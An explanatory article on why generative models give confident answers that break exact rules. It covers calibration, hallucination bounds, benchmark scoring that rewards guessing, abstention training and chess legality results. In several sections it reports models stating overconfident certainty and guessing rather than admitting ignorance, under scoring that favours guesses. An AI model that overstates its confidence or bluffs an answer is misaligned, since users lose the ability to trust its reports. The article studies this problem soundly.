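# Why generative AI models give confident answers that break known rules, and when to trust them

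## How generative models produce answers, and what it means to break a known rule

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new outputs resembling them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, and other generative models produce images, video or molecular structures. Most of what these models produce looks right, and much of it is, but some outputs that look right are wrong. For example, a chatbot may propose a chess move that breaks the rules, in the same even tone it uses to propose a good one. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is false or invalid but presented as correct.

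Such errors are hard to count when people disagree about the correct answer, but much easier when they can test an output against an exact rule. For example, a bishop moves along diagonals, 17 times 24 is 408, and a carbon atom normally forms four bonds. Checking confident answers against rules like these can help assess how much trust the confidence deserves.

### From examples to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes a model small enough to follow by hand. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. Its vocabulary has twelve tokens: the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The training sequences follow one rule, that the most recent even number comes after a plus sign, so 5 3 8 7 + continues with 8. All other tokens are random, with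 a 30% chance of a plus sign and about a 6.4% chance of each number.

During training, the model receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs the probability that each of the twelve tokens comes next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this process thousands of times. If training goes well, the model ends up giving the plus sign a probability of about 30% after 5 3 8 7, and giving nearly all the probability to 8 after 5 3 8 7 +.

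Producing text takes a further procedure, called sampling. A program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. (Many systems first sharpen the probabilities, so that likely tokens win more often.) The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

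A chatbot's model goes through the same loop with a far larger vocabulary and an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions. They also train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This later training changes the probabilities, but the model still produces its answer one token at a time.

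Many image generators work by diffusion instead. In training, a program adds random noise to a clean image over many steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to remove it (Pham, 2026, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*). To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and the network removes a little at each step, making the result more typical of the training images. AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, uses a diffusion module to place individual atoms (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*).

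### Plausible, valid and true

An output is plausible if it resembles the examples the model learned from, and valid if it obeys the stated rules of the domain. An output can be both and still be false or the wrong answer to the question. Suppose someone asks a model for White's best first move in a chess game and the model outputs Bc4 (bishop to the square c4). The move is correctly written and among the most common in recorded games, but it is illegal because one of White's own pawns blocks the bishop. Once both players have advanced their king's pawns two squares, Bc4 becomes legal. Validity depends on the state, in this case the position of every piece, which the text of the move does not contain.

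Suppose White has opened with f3, Black has replied e5, and the model recommends g4 as White's best move. The move is legal, so a program that tests only legality would pass it. But it is about the worst move White could make, because Black's queen can then give checkmate on the next turn.

Papers use the word "valid" in different ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, counting a fluent falsehood as an error and "I don't know" as valid. That suits questions of fact. For games, sums and molecules, it is more useful if "valid" means only that an output follows the rules, since an output can follow every rule and still be the wrong answer.

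### What "confident" can mean

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals that people call a language model's confidence and warns against treating them as interchangeable.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Longer answers get lower products regardless of quality, so researchers often correct for length by taking a root, here the cube root, which gives about 0.71. The probability applies to one particular wording, so if an answer could be worded equally well in five ways, its probability is split among them.

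Another signal is the level of certainty a model gives when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". The last is tone, meaning whether the reply is a hedged answer, a refusal or a plain assertion. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, and all three gave wrong answers. DeepSeek's reply began "Of course!" and went on to "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Most users go by tone because they see the text and not the probabilities behind it.

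A measure of confidence is useful to the extent that it matches accuracy, which is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get seven right.

| Model | Reported confidence | Right answers | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on five answers, 60% on the other five | 4 of 5, and 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
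| B | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 25 points | 0.27 |
| C | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 |

The gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy within each group of answers, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size; researchers call it the expected calibration error. Model B is overconfident by 25 points. Models A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C's figure of 70% gives no hint of which three answers are wrong, while A's lower figure at least marks the riskier half. The Brier score picks up that difference. It squares the distance between each confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and takes the average, so lower is better. For model A the sum is 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.0, or 0.20 per answer. (Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to judge a real model.)

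### The argument

The case for treating a confident output as a guess rests on four premises.

1. Training rewards resemblance to examples.
2. Close resemblance is possible without having the rule.
3. Nothing compares an output with the rule unless a check is learned or added.
4. Confidence does not reliably show whether the output kept the rule.

A confident output is therefore a guess until something checks it. Such guesses may be right 99 times in 100, but without a check, nothing establishes that a particular answer is one of the 99.

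Premise 1 follows from how developers set up training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, defines the goal for generative models in general as making the distribution of their outputs as close as possible to that of the data. The rules of chess are part of that goal only to the extent that the recorded games obey them. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to text in this way produces some errors even when the text contains none. The premise is weaker for later stages of training, where developers can reward correct answers directly, for instance by running a program the model has written.

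The twelve-token model illustrates premise 2. Mahajne and Moldwin recorded its average penalty over 20,000 training steps, along with its rule error, the share of plus signs after which its top prediction was wrong. The penalty fell steeply over the first 2,000 steps and kept falling, but the rule error stayed near 90%, about what chance would give, until roughly step 7,500. During that time the model was learning how often each token occurs and how to tell a plus sign from a number, which lowered the average penalty without teaching it the rule.

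Diffusion models can remain in a similar state after training ends. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained one on small pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. In every training picture, the sun and the shadow lay on opposite sides of the pole, and a straight line ran through the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow. About 30% of the generated pictures lacked one of the three objects. Only one of the rest put the shadow on the wrong side, but the shadows' lengths departed from the straight-line rule. The model had learned which side the shadow belonged on but only approximated its length, and a picture with a slightly wrong shadow looks fine. West, Lu and colleagues had earlier proposed more broadly, in *The Generative AI Paradox*, that skill at generating something need not depend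 on understanding it. In their experiments, models could outperform people at producing text and images yet do worse than people on questions about the same kinds of output. A more direct way to probe the premise is to test for a world model, an internal representation of a domain's states and the rules for moving between them.

As for premise 3, no step of the sampling loop checks the output against the rules. When illegal moves are rare, it is because training has made them improbable, and improbable moves are still sampled occasionally. The network may learn a check, so that its probabilities already reflect the rule, or people may add one from outside, such as a program that rejects illegal moves. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that additions of this kind make generative models usable in research. The developers of AlphaFold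 3 and of the weather model GenCast built theoretical constraints into training, and scientists screen the outputs for likely errors. On Rathkopf's account, the workflow as a whole is reliable, but the model alone would not be.

The evidence for premise 4 is recent and mixed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and estimate its probability of success for each. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Letting the model choose the problems favors overconfidence, because it is more likely to include those whose difficulty it underestimates, but a 51-point gap is still large. On a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported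 about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find.

Other models understate their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and found Claude Opus 4.6 consistently underconfident. It was still the best calibrated of the 15, with a Brier score of 0.103 against 0.367 for the worst, though it was not the most accurate. Two of the models beat the human tester. Reported confidence is therefore informative, and for some models very informative, but to interpret it a user has to know how well calibrated that model is on that kind of question. Developers seldom publish this information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models. Switching from reported certainty to token probabilities does not help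 either. Studies disagree about which is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

*Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (Citizens and Technology Lab, 2026) argues that a system that cannot tell correct statements from incorrect ones can produce a correct one only by accident, and that generative AI is such a system. The first claim is nearly self-evident, but the second assumes that training on examples never gives a model the means to tell the difference, an assumption that critics of the argument reject.

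### The objection that models learn rules

The strongest objection is that a model can learn a rule from examples, and its output is then more than a guess. The twelve-token model eventually did this. After the long plateau, its rule error dropped to nearly zero, and the network is small enough that Mahajne and Moldwin could trace how it follows the rule. The internal representation of a plus sign matches most strongly with that of the latest even number, and the network passes that number's identity to the output. When this model produces an 8 after 5 3 8 7 +, it has carried out a procedure, much as a pocket calculator does.

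*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) describes an experiment designed to exclude the possibility that a model succeeds only because it has seen thousands of similar sequences. It uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Gray hid one entry by switching off the training penalty wherever that pattern occurred. Changing any single cell of the hidden pattern reverses the correct answer, so a method that relies on the most similar known patterns must get it wrong, and Gray proves this for several standard methods. However, the models had to predict four successive rows, and a wrong value for the hidden entry causes errors in later rows that do count towards the penalty. From this indirect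 signal, some two-layer transformers recovered the missing entry with up to 100% accuracy, and an analysis of two fully successful ones showed that they computed the rule exactly.

The result shows that transformers can do this, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. With short training, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. Gray leaves open when anything similar happens in large language models. A high score on unseen cases also does not establish how far a learned rule extends. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to extract a given digit of a number written in a given base and measured 99.83% accuracy on combinations held out of training. They note that this does not prove the procedure would work for numbers of any size.

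A defender of the argument can grant that models learn rules and still ask how a user can tell when a model has learned one. Mahajne and Moldwin could look inside a network with two-dimensional internals, but that method does not scale to a chatbot. For large models the usual evidence is a track record, and Rathkopf points out that past success guarantees little under distribution shift, when a model leaves the conditions of its training. The objector can fairly reply that people trust calculators and accountants on their records, without inspecting the mechanism, so a long record on varied problems should count for a model too. The two sides disagree about whether a rule that a model appears to have learned holds up on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the output shows any sign when it fails. The eight cases that follow test both positions, each against a rule exact enough to show which is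 right.

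## Why models guess birthdays and miscount letters

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3.

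When models guess birthdays or miscount letters, their wrong answers are short and specific, with no hint of doubt. Anyone who can spell can count letters by following a rule, but no rule gives a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues explain both mistakes with one inequality, but its implications for birthdays do not apply to letter counting.

### From judging to generating

The argument compares two tasks. Generating means producing a valid statement, and in this paper "valid" covers both true statements and "I don't know". Judging means looking at a finished statement and deciding whether it is valid. To measure judging, Kalai and colleagues define a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. A language model can take this test if someone treats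 its probabilities as verdicts. Any statement with a probability above 1/|E| counts as valid and all others count as errors, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. A model that does badly on the test must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors.
- err_IIV is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model misjudges.
- V is the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
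- δ (delta) concerns the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the share of the training source they make up.

The factor of 2 comes from errors above the threshold. Each adds more than 1/|E| to err but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Now suppose valid statements below the threshold make up 20% of the training source. If δ is small, the model also gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the threshold. None of these gets more than 1/|E|, so the valid ones together receive at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

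A small example shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose people ask a model for the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the model has learned 80 of them from its training text. For the other 20, it assigns each date of the year a probability of 1/365. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. When the model is used to classify dates as correct or wrong, it makes no mistakes on the 80 people. For the other 20, it marks every date as wrong, because 1/365 is just under the threshold. It therefore misclassifies their true dates, which are half the items about them, so err_IIV is 10%. With δ at zero, the inequality requires an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

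The floor on errors holds only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the training source but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor, and lowering the rest to match, would reduce the average penalty that training minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and training has reached a point where small adjustments no longer help, the slope and δ are both zero. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration, checked at a single threshold. Even a model that had learned nothing and gave every statement the same probability would achieve it.

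### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows what share of birthdays the training text leaves out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five butterflies in a collector's net belongs to a species caught only once, roughly one in five of the next catches will belong to a new species. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never occurred in the training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in that text are singletons, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

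The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". The exact bound subtracts a correction that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for a hundred million examples but under 8% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error rate comes close to the singleton rate, so the guaranteed minimum cannot be much higher. In their 2026 version, they add that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

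The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is nearly true of birthdays. The theorem also explains why models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times and the singleton rate is near zero. But models can still make many errors when the singleton rate is low. They have been prone to inventing citations, even though published works usually appear in many places.

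The 2023 paper also uses an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the paper counts anything the source of the training documents can contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

### Letters, and why the birthday result does not explain broken rules

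The question about the Ds contains everything needed to answer it, so gaps in the training text can't explain the miscounts. Like DeepSeek-V3, Meta's chatbot and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted, and their answers went as high as 6 and 7. One difficulty is that these models receive tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K, and the input doesn't show that EEP has three letters.

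DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the same handicap but counted correctly. It spelled the word out in its intermediate steps, checked each letter and found one D. Assuming that the two models learned from similar text, Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 is a poor model for this task, meaning that it does not represent the rule well. They also consider whether the error comes from distribution shift, because questions about letters are rare in training, but R1's success makes this explanation less likely.

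The trigram model, an older kind of language model, makes this type of error because it predicts each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, and more training text would not help.

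The singleton rate does not predict errors of this kind. Nearly every multiplication of two eight-digit numbers appears at most once in any body of text, so the singleton rate for these problems is close to 100%, yet a short computer program gets all of them right. The birthday theorem does not apply because a single procedure produces all the answers, so they are not independent. The same is true of legal moves in chess, because the same rules determine which moves are legal in every position, including new ones. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of illegal moves or miscounted letters.

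The general inequality still holds for rules. It links frequent rule-breaking to a model's difficulty in telling which outputs obey the rule, but it doesn't explain that difficulty. The network may be unable to represent the rule, or able to represent it without having learned it, or the rule may take more steps than the model carries out before answering. Some rules take too much computation to apply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, where a correct answer exists and is easy to define but no known efficient method finds it.

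The two errors also have different remedies. A web search can supply a missing birthday, but it does not help with counting letters. For that, the model has to count step by step or pass the task to a program that does.

### Why scoring rewards a guess

Training after pretraining could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Of the ten influential benchmarks the team examined, nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed some credit for expressing uncertainty, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

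Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model higher even when it makes far more errors. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told the models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from its greater readiness to guess.

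The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the penalty for several values of t and the expected score of answers with different chances of being right.

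| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score at p = 60% | Score at p = 80% | Score at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

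In 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under two scoring rules. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer looking at a leaderboard would have a reason to leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

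Without the safeguard, the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but far too little. They all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to answer nothing. Users rarely state a penalty outside tests.

These experiments show what a scoring system rewards, but not that past scoring made today's models guess. Better evidence comes from cases where a benchmark is also used for training. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, discusses experiments by Yin and colleagues on reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The researchers rewarded models for correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Afterwards the models were more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the training had not involved tools. On Ravikumar's reading, the models had learned a general habit of always producing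 an answer.

### Later training and calibration

The loss of calibration after pretraining first became widely visible in 2023, when OpenAI published two charts of the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. The probabilities matched the model's accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts to support their account, in which calibration is a by-product of the pretraining penalty and later training with a different objective no longer maintains it.

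GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer research points the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why base models are calibrated even over the meanings of their answers, with different wordings of the same answer grouped together. It predicts this calibration when the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The prediction covers only models trained to match text, and it fails when a model reasons before answering, because the model can't predict that distribution before it has done the reasoning. For example, spelling out a word, as R1 does, improves the letter count but removes this theory's reason to expect calibration.

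Training that rewards verified answers appears to make overconfidence worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error above 30 points for every model tested on problems from the 2023 and 2024 American Mathematics Competitions. During reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, both confidence and overconfidence increased. Rewarding correct answers trains a model to be right rather than just to resemble text, but it can leave users less able to tell when the model is wrong.

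Researchers have proposed several causes of this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one, preference collapse, in which training on people's preferences concentrates probability on one favoured answer, leaving less for others that may also be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to the conversational format. Models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the same answer comes from the user.

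The damage is not permanent, and some current models have little of it. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning harmed calibration and that later training on example answers restored it. Claude Opus 4.6 even tends to understate its certainty. A chatbot is therefore not necessarily overconfident just because its developers used reinforcement learning.

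### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, so it runs from −100 to 100. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

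In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%.

A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, as Fable 5.1 does. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or partially answered about 10%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% it did not get right, or about 69%. We can get the same breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon by working backwards from its net score and hallucination rate.

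| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partial | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 24% | about 7% |

(Rounding makes the breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101%.)

Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly. The chance that any answer it gives is wrong is lower, about one in four on these deliberately hard questions (last row). The hallucination rate can also mislead when comparing models, because it is calculated only from the questions a model didn't get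 right, and there are fewer of these as the model improves. A model that got 99% of the questions right and the other 1% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched, the best scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, according to Ravikumar. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' results, at 57%, and a net score of 20. Together, these figures imply a hallucination rate of about 86%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the leader still scored 54.

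### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, and that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They are replying to several writers who have argued that language models will always hallucinate, a view that the title of the 2023 paper also seems to express.

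In the example of the 100 birthdays, suppose the model answers "I don't know" for the 20 people whose birthdays it never saw. Its error rate is then zero. The training source always gives a date for these people, so the model puts 20% of its probability on statements that never appear in the source. That raises δ from zero to 20 points and lowers the inequality's floor on errors to just below zero. The model is now uncalibrated in the sense that its outputs no longer match the text it learned from. Its reported confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly, so the theorem allows a model to have both accurate confidence estimates and few errors.

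A system can also avoid hallucinating under some stronger impossibility results by declining to answer some questions. Ravikumar describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer every question and treat different wordings of the same question alike. On certain classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic, such a system must hallucinate infinitely often unless it can, in effect, compute when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not claim that current language models meet the theorem's conditions, since they are not that consistent.

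A model that declined every question would make no errors, but it would be useless. Kalai and colleagues cite related theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The practical question is therefore how many correct answers a model gives up for each error it avoids.

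### Rewarding abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, used prompts alone, without retraining, to measure this trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Their prompt asked for a confidence figure, stated the score for each outcome and listed principles such as telling the truth. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions weighted towards obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions with a plain prompt, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56%, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong.

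Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 52 to 20 and correct ones from about 45 to 36. Losing nine correct answers to avoid 32 errors is a good trade for most purposes. The model was still overconfident, though. If it had answered only when it was at least 70% likely to be right, more than 70% of its answers should have been correct, but only 64.5% were.

Inviting the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less consistently across models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, while a small Llama model answered only 0.2%. To check whether the models abstained on questions they would have got wrong, Zong and colleagues made them guess after each abstention. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Keeping the same number of its answers, but choosing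 those with the highest reported confidence, did slightly better, with 32.3% of them wrong. For the other two models, the full prompt did better than choosing by confidence.

Developers can also train models with rewards that favor abstaining over a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models. But the rewards are difficult to set. *KARL* (2026) describes how the obvious choice of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can teach a model to abstain on every question.

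The trouble comes from a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a hard question gets six wrong answers, scored −1 each, and two abstentions, scored 0. The average is −0.75, so the training reinforces abstaining. Early on, most attempts at hard questions fail, so abstaining is reinforced repeatedly. Once every sampled reply is "I don't know", all the scores are equal, no reply is above average and learning stops, even on questions the model could have learned to answer.

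*Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. The penalties define how a finished model should behave, but training on them directly may not produce that behaviour. The method closest to the fix the paper favours rewards correct answers and adds a Brier score for reported confidence, so the model always answers but loses points for overstating its certainty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead proposes, for models that search the web, a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model rarely gets right. This reward changes during training to stop the model from settling into a single response.

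Current models still differ widely in how well they recognise what they cannot know. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, put 3,000 questions to 14 models running without extended reasoning. The questions concerned invented people and things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document the model was given. Models received a combined score from 0 to 1 based on whether they abstained or hedged, avoided flat falsehoods, and reported confidence that matched their accuracy. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models could find information that was in a document, so differences in reading ability do not explain the spread.

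## Illegal moves in chess

A model that proposes Bc4 as White's first move breaks an undisputed rule. The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal in every position, and a short program can list those moves at once. Missing knowledge can't explain the mistake. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) note in *ChessQA* that the standard notations for games and positions are so common online that models have almost certainly seen them in training.

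Most chess games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded, so a model can't play legally just by memorising games. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47. A model that keeps playing legal moves in new positions must therefore have learned something that works like the rules. In most tests, the model gives its moves in a notation such as e2e4 (the piece on e2 goes to e4), in which an illegal move looks just like a legal one.

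### Legality on a public leaderboard

On one public leaderboard, language models play whole games against each other and against chess engines of known strength. At each turn the model receives the current position, the list of moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning it wrote earlier, and it replies with a single move. If the move is illegal, the model gets a message saying so and one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. The leaderboard reports how many of a model's moves were legal on the first attempt.

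The table gives four of the results from mid-November 2026. "High" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The last three columns are calculations for a game in which the model makes 40 moves. They assume that errors are independent and that a retry fails as often as a first attempt.

| Model | Games played | Legal on first attempt | Illegal attempts per game | Games with no illegal attempt | Games lost to a second illegal move |
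|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 61 | 99.5% | 0.2 | 82% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 11 | 98.2% | 0.7 | 48% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (no thinking) | 9 | 93.4% | 2.6 | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 299 | 47.8% | 21 | about 0% | about 100% |

Some of these models have played very few games. If Fable 5.2's 11 games averaged 40 moves each, its 98.2% legal-move rate reflects about eight illegal attempts in 440 moves, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 97.0% to 99.4%. At those rates, between 30% and 79% of 40-move games would have no illegal attempts.

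Legality is also no guide to strength. Claude Fable 5.1 (high) made only legal moves in its four games and lost all four.

### Why one illegal move in 200 matters

If a model plays a legal move with probability p each time, the chance that all 40 of its moves in a game are legal is p^40. For GPT-6 Astra, p is 0.995 and the chance is 0.82, so nearly one game in five would contain an illegal attempt. If only 93.4% of moves were legal, 93 games in 100 would contain at least one illegal attempt.

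On the leaderboard, a program catches illegal moves and the model tries again, so a rare error does little harm. Allowing one retry cuts Fable 5.2's calculated failure rate from about half of all games to about one in 75. A developer could also eliminate these errors by restricting the model's output to legal moves. Without a checker, a single illegal move spoils the game, so the per-game figure is the relevant one. The same arithmetic applies to any long series of steps that must all be valid.

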